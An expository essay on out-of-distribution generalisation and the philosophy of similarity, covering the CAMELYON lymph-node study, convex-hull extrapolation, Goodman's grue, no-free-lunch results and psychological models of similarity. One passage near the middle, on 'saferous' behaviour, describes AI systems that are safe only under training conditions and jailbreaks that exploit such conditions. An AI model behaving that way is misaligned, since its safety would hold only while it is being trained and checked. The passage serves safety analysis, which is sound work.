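# Judging whether a new case is similar enough for a learned generalisation to hold

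## What it means to extend a learned generalisation to a new case

In machine learning, generalisation is the use of a pattern learned from some cases to answer questions about others. A program trained on thousands of labelled photographs of cats and dogs can name the animal in an unlabelled photograph, but it will also return "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an airplane. People who rely on the program therefore have to judge whether a new case resembles the old ones closely enough, and in the right respects, for the pattern to hold. Philosophers discuss this problem in debates about induction, and psychologists study it in experiments on how people categorise things. Chemists and ecologists have working rules for it because they regularly decide whether a model built on one set of compounds, or one stretch of forest, is fit for another.

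A model learns from training cases, each of which usually pairs an input with the correct answer, called its label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. A good fit on these cases is little evidence that the model will do well on new ones, since a model that stored every label would fit perfectly. Developers set some labelled cases aside before training and count the model's errors on this held-out test set afterwards.

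If the test cases and future cases are independent random draws from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution, the error rate on a large test set will be close to the error rate in use. However large the test set, its error rate gives no estimate for cases from another distribution, just as a poll of Dutch voters gives no estimate for Belgian ones. The main mathematical theories of generalisation assume a single distribution. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in general, no guarantees exist for cases from elsewhere.

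Cases from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and cases from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Covariate shift and semantic shift are two ways distributions can differ. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not, so p(y|x), the probability of answer y given input x, stays the same. Under semantic shift, none of the model's possible answers is correct for the new inputs.

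A feature is any property of a case that a model or a person can use. Some features, such as the brightness of a pixel, come with the data, and a model learns others during training. A model's representation of a case is the list of numbers it uses to encode that case internally.

Researchers in this field often measure a model's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that gives tissue samples a tumour score, the AUROC is the probability that a random sample with a tumour scores higher than a random sample without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would produce, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

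### Different, wrong, or outside the concept

Discussions of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs tend to merge three questions: whether the input differs from the training cases, whether the model will be right about it, and whether the concept the model learned still applies to it. If the concept does not apply because none of the possible answers is correct, the model cannot be right. Every other combination of answers to the three questions is possible.

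- A digit reader trained on a group of clerks' handwriting gets a hasty 4 from one of the same clerks and outputs 9. The input is ordinary and the concept applies, but the answer is wrong.
- A dog classifier whose training dogs all stood on lawns gets a dog on a beach and outputs "dog". The input is different and the answer is right.
- A model that sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras gets pictures from cameras at new sites. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real changes of source, the score on this task (macro F1, out of 100) fell from 47.0 to 31.0. The species still have their names, but the model is wrong more often.
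- The cat-dog classifier gets the airplane, which is different from the training cases and outside the concept.
- A classifier of cups and bowls gets a familiar vessel, but this time somebody has put flowers in it, outside the frame. Ilievski and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov's finding that people may call the same object a cup, a bowl or a vase depending on such context. The picture is no different from the training pictures, and neither "cup" nor "bowl" is what people would now say.

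An unfamiliarity score is meant to rise as an input departs from the training cases. It could be high for the dog on the beach and still be low for the hastily written 4. Users usually care about error, and ecologists use it to define a model's area of applicability, which is the set of inputs on which the model's tested error rate should hold.

### One network, two hospitals

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) measures how changing the source of the inputs affects one network that detects breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The images come from the CAMELYON collection of stained tissue sections, introduced in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018). Two hospitals in the Dutch city of Nijmegen supplied ten slides each: Radboud University Medical Center (RUMC) and Canisius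 Wilhelmina Hospital (CWZ). The hospitals used the same pair of dyes but prepared and stained their slides differently, so the colours and textures differ. These differences don't change whether the tissue contains a tumour, so this is approximately a covariate shift.

Pizzochero and Ratti used the slides as *WILDS* supplies them, cut into small square patches, half of them metastatic according to the pathologists' annotations. They trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on up to 32,000 patches from RUMC alone. They started from random weights so that the network learned only from these images, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The AUROC was 0.98 ± 0.02 on two held-out RUMC slides and 0.94 ± 0.01 on all 34,904 patches from CWZ.

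They call the gap of 0.04 small and conclude that the network generalises well. That seems fair for a network that had never processed a CWZ slide, though the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 2 in 100 to about 6. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If the new stain raised every tumour score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but the network would start to label healthy tissue as metastatic.

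We also can't attribute the whole gap to unfamiliarity. *WILDS* illustrates this with a model trained to count wheat heads in European fields. It may do worse in North America because the fields there are unfamiliar, or because the wheat grows more densely and is harder for any model to count, even one trained there. Separating these causes requires keeping the test cases fixed and changing the training cases. The two AUROCs above come from different test sets, so the gap between them mixes both causes.

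The measured gap also depends on what is held out. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a different split of the CAMELYON slides, with three hospitals for training and another for the OOD test. In that split, the ID test patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Pizzochero and Ratti held out whole slides, which is a larger step away from the training data, yet both tests are called "in-distribution". The lymph-node task in *WILDS* shows a substantial drop at the new hospital, but *WILDS* selected datasets with large drops and mentions real shifts that caused none. A gap of 0.04 between two hospitals in one city therefore does not predict the gap at a third.

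### Prediction and accommodation

Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction, but philosophers of science use the word more narrowly. Pizzochero and Ratti, adapting definitions from the philosopher Roger White, say that a theory accommodates a fact if its makers built it to yield that fact, and predicts the fact if the theory yields it without having been built to. Many philosophers hold that successful predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodated facts do. The corresponding question for a trained network is whether training selected it to give this output for this input.

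Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer on an unseen patch is not always a prediction, because training selects for patterns and not for individual inputs. Following Daniel Dennett, they define a pattern as a regularity that allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every pixel. RUMC patches contain patterns of the hospital's own preparation and staining, and patterns that mark metastatic tissue anywhere. A held-out RUMC patch has both kinds, and both shaped the network, so a correct answer on it is an accommodation even though the patch is new. A CWZ patch has the metastasis patterns but a stain that played no part in training, so a correct answer on it falls between prediction and accommodation. If an input shared no pattern with the training data, the network could answer correctly only by luck.

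They argue that the same reasoning does not make Einstein's prediction of the bending of starlight an accommodation, even though gravitational data were already known, because principles from outside the data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, also constrained general relativity. By contrast, the constraints on a network, apart from its data, are generic and would be much the same for any subject.

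Since nobody can inspect the patterns directly, Pizzochero and Ratti use a patch's distance from the training patches as a stand-in. They take the network's representation of the patch (512 numbers, rescaled to length 1), average its distance to the k nearest training patches, and divide by √2 so that the result lies between 0 and 1. With k = 10, the median was 0.11 for CWZ patches that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Errors tend to lie farther from the training patches, but the groups overlap, with about half of the errors and most of the correct answers below 0.19. The change of hospital barely affects this measure. As k grew from 1 to 1,000, the medians for correct answers ran from 0.10 to 0.18 on held-out RUMC patches and from 0.10 to 0.19 on CWZ patches.

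They take this as evidence that the CWZ successes are mostly accommodation. The inference is weaker than it looks because the distances are measured in the network's own representation. A network that discards a difference between two inputs will place them close together even if the difference matters. The shared patterns are also inferred from the success they are supposed to explain. In a further test with the same limit, Pizzochero and Ratti gave ESM-2, a large model of protein sequences, 300 proteins that entered a database about five years after its training data ended. The median score for correct outputs was only 0.17, again with k = 10. Most new database entries are related to old ones, so a recent date does not make a case unfamiliar.

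The account's view of evidence seems right, whatever one thinks of its labels. A network that relied on RUMC's stain would do as well on the RUMC test as one that had learned what metastases look like. The stain at CWZ is different, so a correct answer there counts against the idea that the network relied on RUMC's stain.

### Inside and outside the training data

There is an older way to say how far a new case lies from the old ones. To interpolate is to answer between known cases and to extrapolate is to answer beyond them. With one feature the line is easy to draw: a model fitted to people aged 20 to 60 interpolates at 45 and extrapolates at 80. With several features the usual boundary is the convex hull of the training cases, the set of all their weighted averages

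$$\sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many people believe that models do well inside the hull and badly outside it.

When there are many features, almost every new case falls outside the convex hull of the training cases. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases. On any one feature, a new case from the same source falls beyond their extremes about 2 times in 1,000. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that this happens on at least one is 1 − (999/1001)^1000, or about 86 per cent, and one is enough to put the case outside the hull. The chance of falling outside the hull is even higher, because the hull fills only part of the box that those extremes define. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that when features outnumber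 training cases, the hull is flat and a new case almost never lands in it.

More data help little when there are many dimensions. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, collect the known results for points drawn uniformly at random from a solid shape in d dimensions. The points' convex hull fills most of a cube only once there are about 2.14^d points, and most of a ball only once there are about d^(d/2). For d = 100, that is roughly 10^33 and 10^100 points. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, prove that a broad family of other distributions also requires a number of points that grows at least exponentially with d.

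Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, brought this to bear on working image classifiers. They encoded the million training images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, with a trained ResNet18, kept a random selection of the 512 numbers in each representation, and counted how many test images fell inside the training hull. With 10 numbers it was 90 per cent, with 20 it was 26, and with 30 it was 1. (For a ball they quote a threshold of about 2^(d/2)/d points, which belongs to a different problem, whether every sampled point lies outside the hull of the rest. The correct figure is far larger and helps their case.)

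These test images came from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images well. If nearly every case is an extrapolation, including those a model handles well, calling a case an extrapolation does not help distinguish safe cases from risky ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when the source has not changed.

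Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but objects to the choice of space. If two artificial neurons each respond most strongly at a different point on a line, their pair of responses traces a curve as an input moves along the line between two training cases. The curve leaves the straight segment that joins its endpoints, so the same input can be inside the hull on the line but outside it in the space of responses. He therefore compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several small networks with an autoencoder, a second network that passes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. Eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and nearly all test cases lay inside the hull there.

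That does not quite settle the matter in favour of interpolation, because compression can move a point inside the hull of the others when it was originally outside. Balestriero and colleagues had run eight standard compression methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every corner lies outside the hull of the others, and the resulting two-dimensional pictures did not preserve that fact. Bonnasse-Gahot checked that accuracy survives the compression. This shows that he kept what the classifier needs, but not that the hull in the compressed space means anything.

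With 16 dimensions, about half the test cases fell inside the hull, so he could also compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training case as a guide to errors. Distance was the better guide. Cases inside the hull but far from any training case were prone to error, while cases just outside it but close to a training case were usually right. Hull membership had no reliable effect of its own. The networks were small, the tasks were handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and one poorly performing combination broke the pattern under some distance measures, so this is modest evidence against a sharp boundary. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) likewise replaces the yes-or-no hull test with a graded one, because a prediction just outside the hull may still be trustworthy.

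How far a new case is from the training data depends on which features are used to measure the distance. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* describes points that lie inside the hull of the training data by their raw inputs but outside it by the features the network has learned.

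## Why the data alone do not say which similarities matter

The distance between a new case and the training cases depends on which features are compared, so someone has to choose them. The training data alone can't settle the choice, because many features will have matched the right answers equally well so far, and some of these lead to opposite predictions about the next case.

### Green and grue

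The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds and every one was green. They conclude that all emeralds are green and expect the next one to be green. They seem to be following the rule that a generalisation gains support from its instances.

A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All 1,000 emeralds are grue, so by the same rule they support the generalisation that all emeralds are grue. But an emerald first dug up in 2041 is grue only if it is blue, so the same observations support two incompatible predictions about its colour. No stone has to change colour for this to happen. A held-out test set doesn't help, because every emerald available for testing today is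 both green and grue.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on the words a speaker starts with. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", and could define it as "grue if examined before 2040, and bleen otherwise".

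David Hume had already asked what justifies expecting any past regularity to continue. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that Goodman's question differs. Even if we can't justify any prediction about the future, we treat "all emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture and "all emeralds are grue" as a silly one, and we should be able to say why. Scorzato adds that scientists face this problem in ordinary work, because an experimenter can rescue almost any theory by supposing that the equipment malfunctioned on a particular day, and can test only a tiny fraction of such suppositions.

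### Alike in some respect

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Goodman turned from predicates to similarity itself, which he called "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) explains his argument by analogy with motion. Just as a thing moves only relative to something else, two things are alike only in some respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, we don't know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players. Once she has added that, saying that they are alike adds no information.

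Counting shared properties cannot measure overall similarity, because any two things share endlessly many. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin gave the example of plums and lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, neither can hear well, and so on. Plums and lawnmowers also differ in endlessly many ways. Goodman argued that a property's importance depends on context and interest, so counting only the important properties does not solve the problem. At an airport, for example, the pilot cares about the bags' weight, while the passengers care about their destination.

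### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that the problem remains even when the number of properties is finite. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose we have two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, and we treat each possible set of these animals as a property that only its members have. There are eight such sets: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Two animals share a property when both belong to the set.

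| Pair | Properties they share |
|---|---|
| The two swans, A and B | {A, B} and {A, B, C} |
| Swan A and the duckling | {A, C} and {A, B, C} |
| Swan B and the duckling | {B, C} and {A, B, C} |

Every pair shares exactly two. The general case is no harder. With n objects, a set that contains both members of a given pair may contain or omit each of the other n − 2 objects. That leaves two choices for each of them, so the pair shares

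$$2^{\,n-2}$$

properties, whichever pair it is. Differences don't separate the pairs either, since exactly half of all 2^n sets contain one member of the pair and not the other.

The same thing happens if we start from a short list of features and add everything that we can compute from them. If we describe a zebra, a horse and a barber's pole by two yes-or-no features, striped and hoofed, the zebra agrees with each of the others on one feature, while the horse and the pole agree on neither. Sixteen yes-or-no features depend only on these two, including "striped or hoofed" and "striped but not hoofed". If we count all 16, every pair agrees on exactly eight, so the horse is as similar to the pole as it is to the zebra.

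The proof assumes that every set counts as a property and that all properties have equal weight. Whether the zebra is more similar to the horse or to the pole depends on whether "hoofed" or "striped" has more weight. Few people would accept equal weights for all possible properties, so the theorem is best read as a proof that judgements of similarity already give some properties more weight than others.

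### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this from similarity to prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the training data give the correct answer for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the data perfectly. For any input outside the data, each of the k answers is the output of k^(n−m−1) of these functions, so whatever a learner answers is correct for one in k of them.

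In their example, inputs and answers are both numbers from 0 to 18, and the data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But the function

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. (The "mod 19" means that we keep only the remainder after division by 19.) In total, about 288 quintillion functions fit, and they are spread evenly over the 19 possible answers for 0.

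Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we can't learn from earlier problems which functions to expect, because learning from earlier problems is itself a learning problem. If we treat each earlier problem as one observation and the whole function as its answer, the same count applies, and every possible next function remains equally open.

The count gives equal weight to every function, though most are patternless tables that nobody expects to meet. In practice, a learner can do much better than chance if it favours the kinds of function that actually come up, but it needs that preference before the data can be of any use.

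### Where the weighting might come from

Goodman answered his own riddle by appealing to entrenchment. When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict, he keeps the one whose terms have the longer record of use in predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this reply has had surprisingly little attention. Entrenchment describes fairly well how people make predictions, but relying on it means accepting linguistic habit as the standard of a legitimate prediction. Had our ancestors spoken of grue and bleen, the same rule would favour grue. The past success of "green" is no reason to prefer it, since every prediction about emeralds that has come true for "green" would also have come true for "grue".

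In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. He thought natural selection had fitted this sense to the world, because creatures whose expectations kept failing tended to die before reproducing. The inborn sense works to the extent that the similarities that mattered for survival also matter for the question at hand. Colour, for example, helps people find ripe fruit but is a poor guide in physics. Quine thought that science gradually replaces the inborn standards with better ones.

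In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature is born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 answers, and each day it survives only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. After three days, all the survivors are right about three inputs. If the original population contained every possible function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will be right about a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection can strengthen a bias that the first population already had, but it can't create one. Ebtekar and colleagues add that real evolution did not start from equal numbers, because simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than complicated ones. An image network does not share our ancestry, however. Some networks rely on pixel patterns that people can't see, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner has posed a version of Goodman's riddle about them.

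John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that local background facts, rather than any general rule of induction, justify each inference. A few samples of bismuth are enough to conclude that all bismuth melts at about 271 °C, because samples of one chemical element generally have the same melting point. A few samples of wax support no such conclusion, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Emeralds get their green from traces of chromium or vanadium, and nothing in mineralogy connects a crystal's chemistry with the date someone first looks at it. We could restore the symmetry between green and grue only by rewriting the rest of science to match. Norton argues that the two versions of science might then state the same facts in different words, in which case no evidence could favour one over the other.

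This seems the most useful reply in practice, but the background facts it relies on are also generalisations. Somebody had to learn from samples that elements have fixed melting points, so the question of which similarities to trust arises there too. Where a subject has little established theory, there may be few such facts to draw on.

Another common reply is to prefer the simplest hypothesis, meaning the one with the shortest description, but the length of a description depends on the language. "All emeralds are green" is shorter than the same sentence with a date and an exception. Yet as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes, the odd hypothesis becomes the simpler one once "grue" and "bleen" are available as words. Scorzato discusses an extreme form of this redefinition, in which the amounts by which each of a theory's laws fails are squared and added up, and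 the total is called Ξ. Every theory can then be written as the single law Ξ = 0, each with its own Ξ.

Scorzato thinks that simplicity can survive this if we combine it with measurement. We may choose which words are basic, but we have much less freedom over what we can measure directly. He assumes that one direct measurement always gives a central value and an error range without gaps. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 °C, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose somebody first examines a green stone very close to the critical date, and the clock is slightly uncertain. The result is a single region of possible colours and times in terms of green and blue, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if it was first examined just before the date and bleen if just after.

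According to Scorzato, a device that detects grue directly would require either wider error ranges, which make the theory less accurate, or a new measurable quantity, which makes the theory longer. He therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation that keeps both the logic and the precision of the measurements. By this standard, the grue theory is more complex than the green one, and Ξ = 0 is generally not a fair restatement of a theory. He accepts that a ban on gaps would not be enough by itself, since a crude rule with a long list of exceptions could satisfy it.

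The difference he finds between green and grue looks real, but it depends on what instruments can measure and how precisely. He treats this information as part of each theory's assumptions, and a list of 1,000 green emeralds does not contain it. He also does not offer the difference as a reason to think that the emeralds of 2041 will be green. He wants to explain how scientists choose between theories, and he regards the demand for a guarantee about the future as a restatement of Hume's problem.

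Ebtekar and colleagues also defend a preference for short descriptions, but they make it relative to what the learner already has. Their ideal predictor combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives less weight to longer ones. The programs can consult a store q of all the information available beforehand, including existing languages and software. The main theorem compares this predictor, M^q, with any rival p on any data x:

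$$L(M^q, x) - L(p, x) \;\le\; I^q(p : x) + c$$

Here L is the log loss, a penalty that grows as a predictor gives lower probability to what happens. I^q(p : x) is the information about x that the rival's program contains and q does not, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. So a rival can do much better only if its program already contains information about the answers.

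That is a strong result about rivals, but it doesn't guarantee that M^q will predict well. No computer can run M^q exactly, and the bound does not apply to the number of mistakes, which is what most users of a classifier care about. The weighting also still comes from outside the data, because q determines which programs are short.

Medin and colleagues accept much of Goodman's criticism but deny that it makes similarity useless to psychology. They propose that comparing two things helps to determine the respects in which people compare them, in regular ways that psychologists can study. Asked how a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds typically say both are round and fluffy, while adults say both hold water and give it back. In an experiment by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when he mentioned pets than when he gave no context.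 Infants of 10 to 12 months at first generalised from one container to another by overall likeness, but relied on the bottom instead once they had seen that it helps a cup to hold things.

So similarity is flexible but not arbitrary. Medin and colleagues also consider the objection that similarity ratings look stable only because experimenters and their subjects share an unstated sense of what matters. Even if the regularities are real, they show which respects people use, and those may not be the ones that determine the answer. The right respects also depend on the question. A model that forms the past tense of English verbs has to compare words by sound, while a model of word association has to compare them by meaning.

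### Safe and "saferous"

Ebtekar and colleagues apply Goodman's riddle to the training of AI systems. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people put the system to use. For example, E might be that all requests come in plain language and none in code. "Saferous" means safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so judging by the data alone, developers who train a system on safe responses have equally trained it on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing a condition of this sort.

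This thought experiment shows that more examples of safe behaviour under E cannot settle whether a system has learned to be safe or saferous. Examples in which E fails would rule out this version of "saferous", but not versions based on other conditions that all the examples share. The thought experiment does not show that any system has learned to be saferous, because what a system does when E fails depends on the preferences built into its design and training, which the argument does not specify.

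They also discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal predictor with the same information would make the same mistake, a better algorithm won't fix it, and developers have to find out what information people have that the classifier lacks. Nobody can run the ideal predictor to check, but when a classifier fails, it is still useful to ask whether the ideal predictor would fail too.

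The mathematical results assume equal weighting. If all properties count equally, any two distinct things are equally alike, and if all functions count equally, the data support every answer about an unseen input to the same degree. These results do not show that every weighting is equally good. Judging similarity requires a weighting of features, which has to come from something other than the cases, such as a language, a nervous system, a body of science or the design of a network. More cases can correct a bad weighting, but only if the learner already treats some corrections as more plausible than others.

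## How similarity is defined and measured

Every measure of similarity depends on how features are weighted, and the main measures get their weights from different sources. Psychologists have compared cases by their distance in a space, by the features they share, by the relations between their parts, and by how likely they are to have the same consequences. Machine-learning researchers mostly use cosine similarity to compare a trained network's representations of two cases.

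### Distance

The simplest approach is to treat cases as points in a space and call two cases similar if their points are close together. Physical measurements often give the wrong space. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet they look more like each other than like green, which is between them.

In the early 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard developed a form of multidimensional scaling, a method that represents cases as points in a space. Researchers collect a score for every pair of cases, such as a similarity rating or how often people confuse the two, and an algorithm moves the points until pairs with higher scores lie closer together. Shepard (1987) reported in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* that in such a space, the probability of extending a learned response from one case to another falls approximately exponentially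 with the distance between them. His evidence came from people and pigeons, and covered shapes, colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals.

Shepard argued that a sensible guesser should produce this curve. Suppose a young bird eats a worm and finds it good. Worms vary in shade along a line, and the good ones occupy one unbroken stretch of it, but the bird doesn't know where the stretch begins or how long it is. If the stretch has length s, its starting point could be anywhere in a range of length s and the stretch would still contain the first worm. Starting points in a portion of that range, of length d, would leave out a second worm at distance d from the first. So the second worm is good with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s.

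The bird must then average over the possible lengths. If it assumes only that stretches have an average length of 1/m, the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) gives length s the density me^(−ms). Longer stretches are more likely to contain any particular worm, so after the first worm the density becomes m²se^(−ms). The average is

$$\int_d^\infty \left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right) m^2 s\,e^{-ms}\,ds \;=\; m^2\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,e^{-ms}\,ds \;=\; e^{-md}.$$

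The last step uses the substitution u = s − d, which takes e^(−md) outside the integral and leaves an integral equal to 1. If stretches are 10 shades long on average, a worm 5 shades away is good with probability 0.61, and one 20 shades away with probability 0.14.

Other distributions of length give slightly different curves, but Shepard and Kannappan note in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that any reasonable choice gives a curve close to an exponential. For any distribution, the curve never gets steeper as distance grows, because it is an average of functions that each fall in a straight line to zero and stay there.

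The assumption that the good worms form one unbroken stretch matters more. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, argues that objects of the same basic kind, which tend to be all edible or all poisonous, generally form a connected region in the space of possible objects. He thinks evolution has shaped our mental spaces to fit such kinds. The space therefore already weights the features before the derivation begins.

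Learning can also change the space. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network with 20 stimuli in a row. It learned ten responses in turn, each correct only for stimuli 10 to 14. When it then learned a new response to stimulus 10 alone, that response fell more sharply at the edges of the 10-to-14 group.

Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were. They also asked 2,406 people how likely the item in one picture was to have a fictitious enzyme if the item in the other had it, which produced 390,819 judgements. They built a four-dimensional space from each set of scores and fitted several curves. The table gives the share of the variation in the scores that each curve accounts for.

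| Judgement | Pictures | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.784 |
| Similarity | Fruits | 0.575 | 0.563 | 0.441 |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 0.645 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Shared enzyme | Animals | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.500 |
| Shared enzyme | Fruits | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.301 |
| Shared enzyme | Vegetables | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.184 |

The exponential curve fits better than the straight line in every case, but only slightly better than a quadratic. This is good evidence that generalisation falls steeply and then levels off, but weak evidence that the curve is exactly exponential. The low figures for enzymes are partly due to noisy answers, since the vegetable scores from two random halves of the ratings correlated at only 0.19.

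The correlation between similarity ratings and the enzyme judgements also varied, from 0.71 for animals to 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Because the enzyme does not exist, the experiment can show what people expect but not whether they are right. There is less evidence for sounds. Marjieh and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Chris Sims that included synthesised instrument timbres, but such studies used only about 10 to 20 stimuli.

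The main difficulty with a new case is finding its place in the space. The similarity ratings for each set of 120 photographs took 71,400 judgements, and a 121st photograph would need its own comparisons. Chater and Vitányi (2003) add in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that researchers can infer psychological distance only indirectly and disagree about whether a suitable space exists even for pure tones. Chater and Vitányi propose a more abstract distance, which is small when a simple transformation turns one case into the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart pixel by pixel, but almost identical by this measure.

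Engineers and ecologists usually measure the distance between cases using features they already have. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how features vary together, nearest-neighbour scores use the closest training cases, and the dissimilarity index gives more weight to features that matter more to the model.

### Shared features

The distance from any point to itself is zero, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In "Features of Similarity" (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human judgements of similarity break all three of these rules.

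When similarity is measured as distance, every point is at zero distance from itself, but people recognise some pairs of identical signals as the same more reliably than others. Distance is also the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common.

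The Jamaican example is the least decisive, because the ratings only establish which pairs are closer. Adding a large enough constant to the distance between every two different countries preserves that order, and the route through Cuba is then no longer shorter than the direct one. No such adjustment removes the asymmetry between North Korea and China. The photograph experiments could not have detected such an asymmetry, because Marjieh and colleagues combined the scores for the two directions before fitting any curve.

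Tversky's contrast model replaces points with sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A).$$

The first term measures the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f gives the total importance of a set of features, and θ, α and β set how much each term counts.

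Suppose someone knows four features of zebras and seven of horses, and three of these are the same. Let f count features, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, so that the features of the thing we start from matter more. Then

- the similarity of a zebra to a horse is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.4;
- the similarity of a horse to a zebra is 3 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.4.

For a person who knows more about horses than zebras, the zebra is more similar to the horse than the horse is to the zebra, because the horse's extra features count heavily when the comparison starts from the horse. If α and β were equal, the two similarity scores would be the same.

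The model can describe a wide range of judgements because it accepts any features and any weights, but for the same reason we can't use it to predict which features of a new case will matter. It also treats features as an unordered list. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" share the features dog, cat and chasing, but they describe different events.

### Matching relations

Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, compare cases by lining up the relations between their parts. One of their examples comes from Johannes Kepler, who thought that a power from the sun pushed the planets around it and wondered how they could also move closer and farther away. He compared a planet to a boat on a river. The current pushes the boat only downstream, but the ferryman can steer it from bank to bank. The planet and the boat have the same role in their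 systems, as do the sun's power and the current, even though neither pair looks alike.

The matching pairs each part of one case with at most one part of the other, and if two relations match, the things they relate must match too. In the proportion 1:3 :: 3:9, the first 3 therefore corresponds to 9 rather than to the other 3. People also prefer to match a connected system of relations, such as a chain of causes, over the same number of unconnected relations.

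A computer program called the structure-mapping engine follows these rules in three stages. It first pairs every relation in one description with every identical relation in the other, even if the pairs conflict. It then groups the pairs into consistent clusters, and merges the clusters into one or a few complete mappings. If the two cases are "the sun moves the earth" and "the earth moves the moon", the program finds one mapping that pairs the earth with itself and another that pairs the earth with the moon. It ranks the second higher, which keeps the roles the same. Once it has a mapping, it uses further facts connected to the matched system in one case as guesses about the other.

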